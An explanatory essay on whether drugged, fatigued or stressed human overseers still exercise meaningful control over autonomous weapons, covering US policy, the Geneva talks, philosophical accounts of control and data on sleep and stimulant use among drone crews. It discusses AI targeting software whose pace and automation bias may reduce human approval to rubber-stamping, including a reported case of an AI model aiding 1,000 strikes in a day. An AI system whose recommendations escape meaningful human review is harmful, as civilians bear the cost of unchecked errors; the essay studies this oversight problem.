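# Whether drugged, fatigued or stressed human overseers still provide meaningful control of autonomous weapons

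## Human control of autonomous weapons and the people who exercise it

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon can find and attack targets without anyone choosing each one. Several navies and armies have used defensive autonomous weapons for decades. Governments that want to keep these weapons under control rely mostly on a human overseer who approves the attack, supervises it or can stop it. Many overseers work through the night, often under stress, and their military service may issue them drugs to keep them awake.

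In an invented case, an operator in a command post has been awake for 20 hours at ten past four in the morning. The operator took a stimulant tablet at midnight, and the post came under mortar fire an hour ago. Software that combines drone video with intercepted radio signals marks a lorry as a rocket launcher and recommends a strike. The lorry is about to enter a village, so the operator has about 15 seconds to approve or reject the strike, and approves it.

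The pace, at least, is realistic. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes commanders whose time to authorise a strike is "measured in seconds". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the AI model Claude reportedly helped the US military orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war in Iran. That is an average of one attack every 86 seconds, although many staffs would have been working in parallel.

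### In, on and out of the loop

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, and the term is in dispute even inside the US government (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). The most widely used definition comes from US Directive 3000.09, the current version of which is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...", where "engage" means attack.

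Officials and scholars also sort weapons by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

A weapon with a human in the loop needs a person's approval to attack. The American Patriot air-defence missile works this way in its semi-automatic mode. The software tracks and ranks incoming aircraft and missiles, but an operator must authorise each launch.

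A weapon with a human on the loop attacks unless a person stops it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on the ships of the US Navy and other navies, fires at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic, and the crew can stop it.

A weapon with a human out of the loop attacks without anyone being able to intervene. The Israeli Harpy drone is the usual example. A crew launches it towards an area and has no further role. The drone circles there until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives on the source.

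These labels describe a way of using a weapon more than the weapon itself. When a Patriot crew switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode, the human moves from in the loop to on the loop. The labels also fit the American categories imperfectly. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates "autonomous" with out of the loop and "semi-autonomous" with in the loop. But the Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises and can override it, so its category includes both Phalanx and Harpy.

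The software in the invented case would count as semi-autonomous at most. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritize targets and bring them to the operator's attention, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. Some analysts find this too narrow. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

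In the United States, three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls under one of four exemptions. Three of the exemptions depend on a human operator. One covers semi-autonomous weapons, and the other two cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects rather than people. These weapons receive lighter review partly because an operator is present. If the operator approves whatever appears on the screen, a weapon classified as semi-autonomous is in practice choosing its own targets, and nobody has reviewed it as a weapon that does so.

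### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the article in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In an April 2013 paper on British policy, the group called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. British ministers had already given assurances that people would remain in charge of weapons, and the group used the word "meaningful" to question how much those assurances guaranteed. In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that someone who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without clarity of mind or awareness of the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Philosophers and lawyers have since developed fuller theories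 of what such control requires.

States began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Many delegations took up the phrase "meaningful human control" at the first meeting, partly because nobody had defined it closely and a state could endorse it without committing itself to a ban. In 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts replaced the informal meetings. In 2019 the states in that group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which mention human responsibility and "human-machine interaction" but not meaningful human control.

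The United States has consistently resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" and has an older formula of its own. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, some months before Article 36's paper. The general standard in the 2023 text requires weapons to be designed so that both commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

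The American standard requires human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service explains as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. On that reading, a ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun before entering a dangerous strait has exercised judgment over the use of force, though the captain may never see the missile that the gun shoots down. The standard calls for "appropriate" levels of judgment, and in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" "a flexible term" with no single level of judgment for every context. A commander can therefore meet the standard through decisions made hours before the attack, while rested. A requirement for control over each attack would depend far more on whoever is at the screen when it happens.

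The directive requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in exercising judgment. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must either break off or obtain "additional operator input", so difficult cases may return to the operator. The directive lists human error first among the causes of weapon failure, yet no provision deals with the operator's sleep, stress or medication. Where the armed forces address these, they do so in separate rules on aviation, duty hours and health.

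This text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review of the policy every year after that. It is unclear whether the Department met the 3 September deadline, and the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. By law the Secretary of Defense must tell the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

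While the rewrite was pending, a defence official told NOTUS that the military ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that this has always been so under the directive. The directive contains no such rule, and much of it sets out how to approve weapons that pick targets without an operator. The official also said the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define that judgment.

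### Where the Geneva talks stand

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without opening the formal negotiations on a binding treaty that supporters of new law had hoped for. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few objections can block a proposal. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

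The states gave the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is done, and the experts will make a recommendation. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion.

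Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The coalition wants a treaty, and "open to" is a broad category, but even a much lower count would be a large bloc.

In June the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), guardian of the Geneva Conventions, urged states in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. During the conference week the ICRC (2026) warned them to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Afterwards the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Since 2021 it has held that states should prohibit autonomous weapons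 that target people, and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and should restrict the rest. The restrictions it proposes include limits on targets, area and duration, and effective human supervision with the means to intervene in time, which assumes that the supervisor is fit to supervise.

### Sleep loss, stress and three drugs

Adenosine, a chemical by-product of the brain's energy use, builds up during sleep loss. It reduces the activity of nerve cells, so the urge to sleep grows with every waking hour. Caffeine works by blocking adenosine. The body clock also increases sleepiness, most strongly in the hours before dawn. Researchers distinguish total deprivation, meaning no sleep for a stated number of hours, from restriction, meaning too little sleep over several nights. A battle that runs through two nights causes total deprivation, while a rotating shift at a drone base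 is more likely to cause restriction.

Acute stress is the body's response to an immediate threat. Within seconds, the nervous system releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, which speed up the heart and breathing and send blood to the muscles. Over the following minutes, the adrenal glands release cortisol, a hormone that frees sugar for energy. Soldiers under fire are the most obvious example, but an operator thousands of kilometres from the target can also experience acute stress, for instance while friendly troops are calling for help over the radio.

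Dextroamphetamine is a stimulant that makes nerve cells release more dopamine and noradrenaline, chemical messengers involved in alertness and drive. It keeps people awake, raises heart rate and blood pressure, and can cause dependence. Doctors prescribe it for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and narcolepsy, an illness that causes sudden sleep. The US Air Force has given it to aircrew on long missions, and pilots call the tablets "go pills".

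Modafinil is a newer drug for narcolepsy. It slows the reabsorption of dopamine, though pharmacologists have not fully settled how it keeps people awake. It generally strains the heart less than amphetamine and carries a lower risk of dependence, which partly explains why armed forces took an interest. The US Air Force has allowed it on some long flights since the early 2000s.

Propranolol is a beta-blocker, a drug that blocks some of the receptors on which adrenaline and noradrenaline act. It slows the heart and eases the pounding and trembling of fear, and it also enters the brain. Doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure, irregular heartbeat and migraine, and some musicians take it for stage fright. Armed forces do not issue it as they do stimulants. Soldiers are more likely to encounter it as an ordinary prescription, or in research on whether it can prevent or treat post-traumatic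 stress. It matters for human control of weapons because it acts on the physical effects of fear and distress, which may be part of how a person decides whether to kill.

### A weaker decision and a loss of control

Experiments could test whether being awake for 20 hours, being under fire or taking a stimulant impairs the decision to approve or reject a strike, the question raised by the operator in the invented case. The effect may differ between parts of that decision. An operator has to notice the alert, check the software's recommendation, weigh the risk to the village, make a moral judgment and, if necessary, hold fire. A drug that helps the operator notice the alert could do nothing for the other steps, or make one of them worse.

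If drugs, fatigue or stress do weaken an operator's decisions, experiments alone cannot settle whether human control then fails. People have always made decisions in war while exhausted and afraid, and armies have treated those decisions as their own. A tired operator who still understands the target, has time to think and can refuse may have enough control, even if a rested one would choose better. An operator who no longer takes in what is on the screen may have none. Control may also rest partly with people who acted earlier, such as the commander who set the mission's limits or the engineers who tested the software, and in that case the operator's failure would not end it.

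## What meaningful control requires of a person

Writing on meaningful human control is mostly about how to design and use the weapon, and much less about the condition of the person overseeing it. But three accounts are precise enough to show what that person must be able to do.

### Three roles for a human being

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini derive the human's role from three common objections to autonomous weapons. Both are members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics who want limits on military robots. ICRAC has no link to the Red Cross.

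Critics object that these weapons cannot reliably follow the laws of war, which require attackers to tell civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. A person must therefore serve as a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. Critics also fear an accountability gap. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, and if a machine chose the target, perhaps nobody had one. So a person must be in a position to answer for the attack. Finally, critics argue that human dignity requires a moral agent to make decisions about people's lives, and that a machine is not one.

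Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to serve as fail-safes, act as moral agents and be accountable for what the weapon does, but impairment need not damage all three roles equally. An exhausted operator who overlooks a school beside the launcher has failed as a fail-safe, but may still be a moral agent and may still have to answer for the resulting deaths.

They also set a standard for the quality of the person's involvement. Training must teach operators how the system tends to fail, and the screen must show information they can understand. By default, a person would pick the target, either unaided or from several that the software suggests. States would have to agree an exception before the software could pick a single target for a person to approve, for instance when planners had already selected the target or a person had confirmed that no civilians were present. A lorry that turns up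 at ten past four and is about to enter a village fits neither example, so under these rules the operator in the invented case should not be asked just to approve the software's choice, however well rested they are.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with a theory of responsibility for everyday actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people control an action if the process behind it is their own and would respond to strong reasons against acting. Someone drugged through no fault of their own, with a potent drug, causes their actions but doesn't control them, because reasons against acting make too little difference to what they do.

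Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to the whole arrangement of people, software and weapon. Their tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it. They borrow the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which turns on what would have happened had the facts been different. Suppose an operator uses a drone's video feed to find out whether children are near a target. The operator's belief tracks the fact if two statements hold:

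- If children were there, the operator would believe that they were.
- If no children were there, the operator would not believe that they were.

One correct answer does not establish either statement. In one of their examples, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, an operator who approves whatever the software marks in red may be right for months, but would also have approved the wrong lorry if the software had marked it.

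The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Tracing fails if the programmers know the weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders who accept it and overrate the weapon.

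Neither condition has to be met through the operator in particular. The system could track the reasons of a commander or a designer, so control does not automatically end when the operator is drowsy. But where everyone else relies on the operator to catch errors, tracking depends partly on the operator's alertness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that a person in the loop may lack "the psychological capacity to respond appropriately under the circumstances".

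### Deliberate and automatic reasoning

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), then chair of ICRAC, writes that deliberate reasoning is slow and draws on attention and memory, so stress or pressure to decide quickly easily disrupts it. That leaves automatic reasoning, the kind people use to ride a bicycle.

People who reason automatically settle ambiguous cases without feeling doubt. They invent causes and intentions, for example by mistaking men loading muckrakes onto a truck for men loading rifles. They tend to accept what a computer suggests. They also form an explanation from the evidence in front of them and overlook what is missing, so they take a man firing a rifle for an enemy when they haven't seen the wolf hunting his goats.

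Sharkey concludes with five necessary conditions for meaningful control. A commander or operator should:

1. be fully aware of the target area when a specific attack begins;
2. be able to perceive and react to anything that has changed since the planning;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to deliberate on the target, the need for the attack and the likely harm;
5. have a means of calling the attack off quickly.

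Psychologists dispute whether thought divides so neatly into two kinds, and an overseer sometimes needs a trained reflex. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, count it as a real decision when someone overseeing a factory robot hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before the robot would injure a worker. Their view is easier to reconcile with Sharkey's if stopping and approving make different demands on the overseer. A reflexive stop may mean missing a target, which can be serious if the lorry does carry rockets, but a reflexive approval can kill people whom nobody looked at.

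### The abilities an overseer needs

Taken together, the accounts imply five abilities. The table applies them to the operator whose software has marked a lorry as a rocket launcher.

| Ability | What the operator has to do | Why control needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | See the alert, and see that the lorry is nearing houses | Sharkey requires overseers to perceive changes since the planning |
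| Checking | Compare the software's label with the video and the radio signals | Tracking fails if the operator would approve a wrong label too |
| Weighing risk | Set the chance of error and the danger to the village against the danger from the rockets | A fail-safe must prevent excessive harm to civilians |
| Judging morally | Decide whether killing these people, at this risk to others, is justified | Amoroso and Tamburrini reserve such decisions for a moral agent |
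| Stopping | Withhold approval, or break off the attack, once that seems right | A judgment that the operator cannot act on controls nothing |

Judging and stopping need separate entries because a person can lose one ability and keep the other. Chatham House, a London research institute, similarly distinguishes between drugs that might damage soldiers' understanding of what they are doing and drugs that might destroy their capacity to control their behaviour.

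Sterz and colleagues are unusual in naming impairment directly. They consider oversight effective when the overseer has causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. They write that overseers may lack self-control when severely sleep-deprived or under the influence of substances. They give this as an example, without experiments to support it, and their subject is high-risk AI under European law rather than weapons. They treat ordinary exhaustion as less serious, saying it makes self-control and knowledge harder to maintain.

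Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes replacing "meaningful" control with "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted. These users recognise when they are too tired, stressed or distracted to make a good decision. Operators need this skill to weigh risk, because those who misjudge their own state will also misjudge how likely they are to be making a mistake.

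### Results, opportunity and degree

A person can have meaningful control of a weapon and still use it unlawfully. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war and uses it anyway, for an unlawful attack. The weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is guilty. A machine might also hit only lawful targets while nobody controlled it, so good results do not prove control. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against autonomous weapons even assuming that they would follow the rules of war better than people do.

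A drug that reduces operators' errors therefore does not necessarily improve their control, and a mistaken strike does not prove that control was missing. How much outcomes matter depends on the human's role. A fail-safe is there to prevent harm, whereas the argument for human involvement based on dignity would stand even if the human made more mistakes than the machine. In an article summarised by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025), Jovana Davidovic argues that policies should state why humans should be involved and in what way.

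Overseers also need time and information to use their abilities. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, holds that control is meaningful only if the system gives operators enough time to understand the information and decide. A lack of opportunity also changes how people see their own role. In a study reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. The study measured feelings rather than actual control, but overseers who feel less involved may well monitor less carefully.

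Finally, control can weaken without disappearing. Sterz and colleagues treat effective oversight as a matter of degree and call overseers effective if they are effective enough for the context, but they don't specify how much is enough. It is easier to say when oversight is completely ineffective.

Let *p* be the probability that an overseer rejects a wrong recommendation from the software, and *q* the probability that the same overseer rejects a right one. If *p* equals *q*, the decision does not depend on whether the recommendation is right, and the overseer adds no control. The more *p* exceeds *q*, the more the decision depends on whether the recommendation is right.

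In an invented example, a rested overseer rejects 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones, a difference of 70 percentage points. After a night without sleep, the same overseer might reject 55 per cent of wrong recommendations and 15 per cent of right ones, a difference of 40 points, so control is weaker but still present. An overseer who rejects 5 per cent of both kinds exercises no control, and neither does one who rejects half of both, although the second would look far more independent.

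The measure is partial. It covers software errors, and an overseer could catch all of those without ever considering whether a correct strike was worth the harm. It also describes a series of decisions, so it gives only indirect evidence about any single one.

### Four invented overseers

Suppose that four other overseers receive the same recommendation to strike the lorry.

An overseer may have slept for eight hours, have ten minutes and a clear video feed, and still approve every recommendation without looking. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes supervisors like this, who seem to do their duty but have given up independent judgment. This overseer has the ability and opportunity to exercise control, but *p* and *q* are both zero, so control is absent. That makes the overseer easier to blame, because nothing prevented them from doing the job. Identifying such a person requires seeing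 how they respond when the software is wrong, because a long run of approvals could mean that the software was right every time.

Another overseer has been awake for 30 hours but is careful, watching the video twice, phoning a second analyst, and rejecting the strike if doubt remains. This overseer has less control than after a night's sleep, but still has a fair chance of catching a wrong label and rejecting the strike. That judgement would change if the lorry were 15 seconds from the village, leaving too little time for these checks, or if the overseer were too exhausted to notice any reason for doubt. Sterz and colleagues don't say how many hours without sleep count as "severely sleep-deprived", and the number can't be derived from the accounts alone.

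A third overseer took a stimulant at midnight and feels excellent. This overseer sees every alert at once and would promptly call off the attack if they judged it wrong, but they trust first impressions and rarely reach that judgment. They can still notice problems and stop the attack, but they check and weigh risk poorly. Unlike the person on the potent drug in Fischer and Ravizza's example, this overseer would still change their mind if the evidence were striking enough. Control is partial, and the loss is hard for a supervisor to spot because the overseer may look like the most capable person in the room. Whether stimulants really make people overconfident is a question for experiments to answer.

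The last operator has slept well and taken no drugs, but has only three seconds. That is long enough to press a button but too short to compare the video with the radio signals or to think about the village. The operator has no meaningful control over this strike, and more sleep would not change that. Three seconds might be enough against a missile flying towards a ship, because the captain dealt with the harder questions before switching the gun on, and the main question left is whether the object on the radar is a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that such defensive systems may need separate rules, because they can outpace human reactions.

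### The argument against relying on impaired overseers

The two unimpaired overseers lack control of the strike, while the two impaired ones keep some. Impairment alone therefore does not show that control has failed, and the case against relying on impaired overseers needs several further steps.

1. Meaningful control requires the overseer to have the five abilities at the moment of decision.
2. Military operations often impair those abilities.
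3. The impairment is large enough to defeat control, rather than merely weaken it.
4. The available remedies do not restore the abilities.

Therefore, a nominal overseer often provides no meaningful control.

The conclusion follows only if the premises are true of the same overseers. If mild tiredness were common and near-collapse rare, operations would often impair overseers but only sometimes leave them without meaningful control.

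Premise 1 is partly a claim about what control means, so a convincing counterexample could refute it but measurements alone cannot. The counterexample would be an attack in which the overseer lacked one of the abilities, but people who acted earlier had understood the situation well enough, and set tight enough limits, that the attack was still responsive to their reasons. The ship's gun may be such a case. Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that some weapons may permissibly attack without supervision, and an article in Just Security describes human control as a series of judgments across a weapon's life.

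Duty logs, sleep records and prescriptions could settle premise 2 if they covered the people who approve or supervise attacks. The premise would be false if most of these people were rested, calm and unmedicated when they made their decisions. Figures for soldiers in general are a poor substitute, since an infantry platoon in combat may sleep far less than a targeting staff that works in shifts.

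To test premise 3, researchers would have to give rested and impaired overseers the same realistic recommendations, some of them wrong. The premise would be doubtful if the impaired group still rejected wrong recommendations much more often than right ones, even if it did worse than the rested group. Slower reactions on a laboratory test would do little to support the premise. If the rested group also approved nearly everything, control was missing before anyone was impaired, and the cause would be the task or the software. Averages can mislead, because a group whose score falls by a third may consist of many people who cope and a few who have stopped checking. Each ability needs its own test, since losing one could defeat control even if the other four remained.

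A trial would refute premise 4 if it showed that a remedy units can use in the field, such as a nap or a shorter shift, restored all five abilities to near their rested level. A stimulant that restored only noticing would not be enough. The conclusion could be wrong even if premise 4 is true, because a remedy might work without restoring any ability. A tired overseer given more time, or a second person at the screen, could catch the wrong recommendations even if the first overseer stayed just as tired.

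## How often military overseers are tired, stressed or medicated

People who argue against relying on impaired overseers assume that military operations often impair them. Most of the evidence concerns sleep, and most of it comes from the United States, whose armed forces have surveyed their members about sleep for more than a decade. Few of the people in these surveys approve or supervise attacks. Drone crews come closest to that role, because they watch targets on a screen and sometimes fire the weapon.

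### Soldiers at home and on deployment

Most US service members say they sleep six hours or less a night, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2024), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. The Department of Defense recommends at least seven. Just over a third of active-duty soldiers reported seven hours or more in army surveys, according to AUSA's *GAO Urges More Efforts to Combat Troops’ Fatigue*.

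GAO also surveyed people in jobs prone to fatigue, including pilots, drone pilots and nuclear missile crews. Some reported problems such as falling asleep at work or nearly colliding with another aircraft. More than a quarter of the officers who replied slept six hours or less, and half rated their sleep as poor or extremely poor, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon needs to wake up on troops' lack of sleep, watchdog says* (2024). On those figures, short sleep is less common in these jobs than in the forces as a whole, perhaps because aircrew have protected rest before flying. But only 245 of the 1,720 people GAO selected gave usable replies, and GAO warns against generalising from them.

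Soldiers on deployment also sleep little. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2016) summarises an anonymous survey of US Army combat platoons in Afghanistan in 2013. The soldiers averaged five to six hours of sleep a night, and 34.1 per cent said they had fallen asleep on guard duty. Accidents that affected the mission were reported by 14.6 per cent. The soldiers blamed sleepiness for half of those accidents, so roughly 7 per cent reported an accident they put down to tiredness.

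*Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* (Gibbons, McManus and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 679 soldiers and states that insufficient sleep caused impulsivity and poor judgement. A single survey cannot establish that, because platoons in the heaviest fighting probably slept least and also had the most chances to make mistakes. The survey is better evidence of how much soldiers slept than of how sleep loss affected them.

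All these figures are self-reported. Wrist sensors, which infer sleep from lack of movement, offer an independent measure. *Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers* reports that sensors recorded an average of 12.7 hours of sleep during a 96-hour combat exercise, a little over three hours a day. The soldiers marched about 108 kilometres with heavy loads, so the exercise was closer to the extreme of military life than to an ordinary week in a command post.

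People's accounts of their sleep can differ widely from sensor recordings. *Actigraphy in Post Traumatic Stress Disorder* describes a comparison over 241 nights in 21 veterans who had suffered from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The sensors recorded 51 minutes more sleep a night than the veterans' diaries. PTSD disturbs sleep, so serving soldiers may misjudge theirs by a different amount, or in the other direction. Even if the soldiers in Afghanistan had underestimated their sleep by 51 minutes, they would still have averaged less than seven hours.

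### Drone crews

Chappelle, Swearingen and colleagues (2017), in *Reassessment of Occupational Health Among U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, surveyed 1,161 people who operated armed Predator and Reaper drones from the continental United States. They were pilots, sensor operators (who aim the cameras and guide the missiles) and intelligence coordinators. About 40 per cent of those invited took part.

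About 80 per cent of them worked shifts, and 39 per cent worked more than 50 hours a week. Before work, 67 per cent slept six hours or less, compared with 19 per cent on days off. The work schedule therefore seems to explain much of the short sleep, although some people were probably catching up on their days off. More than half said they had found it hard to drive to or from work because they thought they might fall asleep.

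These answers describe sleep restriction rather than total deprivation. They don't show how often crew members stay awake for 20 hours, like the operator in the invented case. Someone who wakes at 2 p.m. and works from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. has been awake for 16 hours by the end of the shift.

In *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (2018), Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford studied 72 of the 145 crew members in one Reaper squadron that did not have enough crew for its missions. Its shifts had grown from 8 hours to 12, and commanders often waived the rules on rest. The squadron's leaders were already worried about fatigue, so its results are likely to be worse than those of a fully staffed unit.

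Among the pilots, 30 per cent felt sleepy before a mission and 48 per cent afterwards. Among the sensor operators, the share rose from 16 to 38 per cent. More than half of each group arrived at least moderately fatigued. In interviews during missions, about 62 per cent of those who answered said fatigue was affecting their performance. Most of the others said it was not, but they also felt tired and had found ways to cope, such as walking around or drinking a lot of caffeine.

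The researchers also asked crews to rate their own performance through the shift, from −3 (their lowest) to 3 (their highest), with 0 as their usual level. The table gives the averages for 35 people on each shift.

| Shift | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 0.66 | 1.86 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −1.06 |
| PM | 1.29 | 1.63 | 0.20 | −0.66 | −1.49 |

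On both shifts, crews thought they were at their best after three hours and well below their usual level at the end. Nobody checked these ratings against a test or errors in the missions. Some crew members said an "adrenaline rush" at critical moments made them less tired, so they may feel most awake during a strike, whether or not they are thinking clearly.

High stress was less common than fatigue in this squadron. Between 13 and 15 per cent of crew members reported high stress before a mission, and 8 to 10 per cent afterwards. Most published research on drone crews' distress concerns lasting illness, which is a poor guide to stress at the moment of decision. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months, compared with the 10 to 18 per cent typically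 found in deployed combat troops. The rate may be lower among operators because they work far from danger, because some hide their symptoms, or because doctors do not diagnose PTSD in people who were never in danger themselves.

The US defence act for fiscal 2026 orders a study of drone crews' mental health, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. The listed conditions include depression, burnout and moral injury (the distress of having acted against one's conscience), but not sleep problems.

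Similar figures from other countries are harder to find. In *Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 drone operators in one Chinese military unit at high altitude. Insomnia affected 40.3 per cent, fatigue 33.9 per cent and memory problems 45.2 per cent. The altitude may account for part of this, since thin air disturbs sleep, but the operators' work schedule ranked as the most important risk to their health, just ahead of altitude.

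### Stimulants, sleeping pills and propranolol

The United States is the only Western country whose armed forces officially authorise amphetamines on operations, according to Chatham House. The US Air Force withdrew dextroamphetamine (Dexedrine) in the early 1990s and reinstated it in 1996. Pilots had to try it on the ground to check for side effects before using it on operations.

Military pilots' use of stimulants became notorious in 2002, after an American pilot who had taken Dexedrine killed four Canadian soldiers by mistake at Tarnak Farm in Afghanistan. The Air Force replied that crews had used the drug on hundreds of missions without incident. Chatham House describes the pilot's dose as low, about the same as several cups of coffee.

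The US and Singaporean air forces have approved modafinil, and the United States and Britain have tested it for military use. Brown, Berry and Schmidt (2013) wrote in *Sleep and Military Members* that some parts of the military were using it to suppress the normal urge to sleep, and noted concerns about addiction and recreational use.

These rules and approvals mostly concern aircrew. There appear to be no published counts of how many people take amphetamine or modafinil while approving or supervising attacks from the ground. Unauthorised use is harder still to measure because people risk punishment for admitting it, so even an anonymous survey would probably miss some users.

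Caffeine use is much better documented. About two thirds of the crew members in the Reaper squadron said they used it during missions. Science News' *Some service members sleep too little* reported that, among service members in Afghanistan in 2010, those who had three or more energy drinks a day were more likely than others to sleep badly, or to doze off in briefings or on guard duty. The drinks may have disturbed their sleep, but exhausted people also have more reason to drink them.

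Some overseers take drugs to help them sleep. In the survey by Chappelle and colleagues, 15 per cent had sought a prescription medicine for this purpose, and 23 per cent had sought one over the counter. Respondents named Ambien most often among the prescription drugs, although many wrote that Air Force regulations prevented doctors from prescribing it. Sleeping pills may help people on rotating shifts arrive rested, but some leave people drowsy if they have to get up too soon.

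There appear to be no figures on propranolol use among people who oversee weapons. They would mostly get it on an ordinary prescription, so their use would be recorded only in their medical records. Counting the users would mean matching those records to the names of people who approve attacks.

### Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine's drone crews work under much worse conditions than the American crews in these surveys. Russia's Rubicon drone unit hunts them behind the front line, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on Ukraine's experience with AI. Many front-line units are at only 50 to 60 per cent of full strength. These losses and shortages make long hours and acute stress very likely, though they do not show how much any operator slept.

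The same article describes Avengers, Ukrainian software that analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week. People check the targets, and the software does not fire weapons. The article raises the question of when this checking becomes a fiction because "exhausted analysts and commanders" approve whatever the software proposes. Its evidence that they are exhausted is the number of targets.

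That number alone is not enough to work out how hard anyone works. At 12,000 a week, a new target appears on average every 50 seconds. If 60 analysts a day each worked an eight-hour shift and shared the targets equally, each would check about 29, or one every 17 minutes. With only six analysts a day, each would check one every 100 seconds. How tired or stressed the analysts were would also depend on how long they had been awake and how much care each target needed.

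In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the reported pace of 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours was well above what most targeting staffs have had to handle. In an April 2026 policy paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping under such conditions because of automation bias, short decision times, and the gap in speed between machines and people. All three would affect a rested overseer too. The group also says it is unclear whether analysts can properly assess the AI's recommendations.

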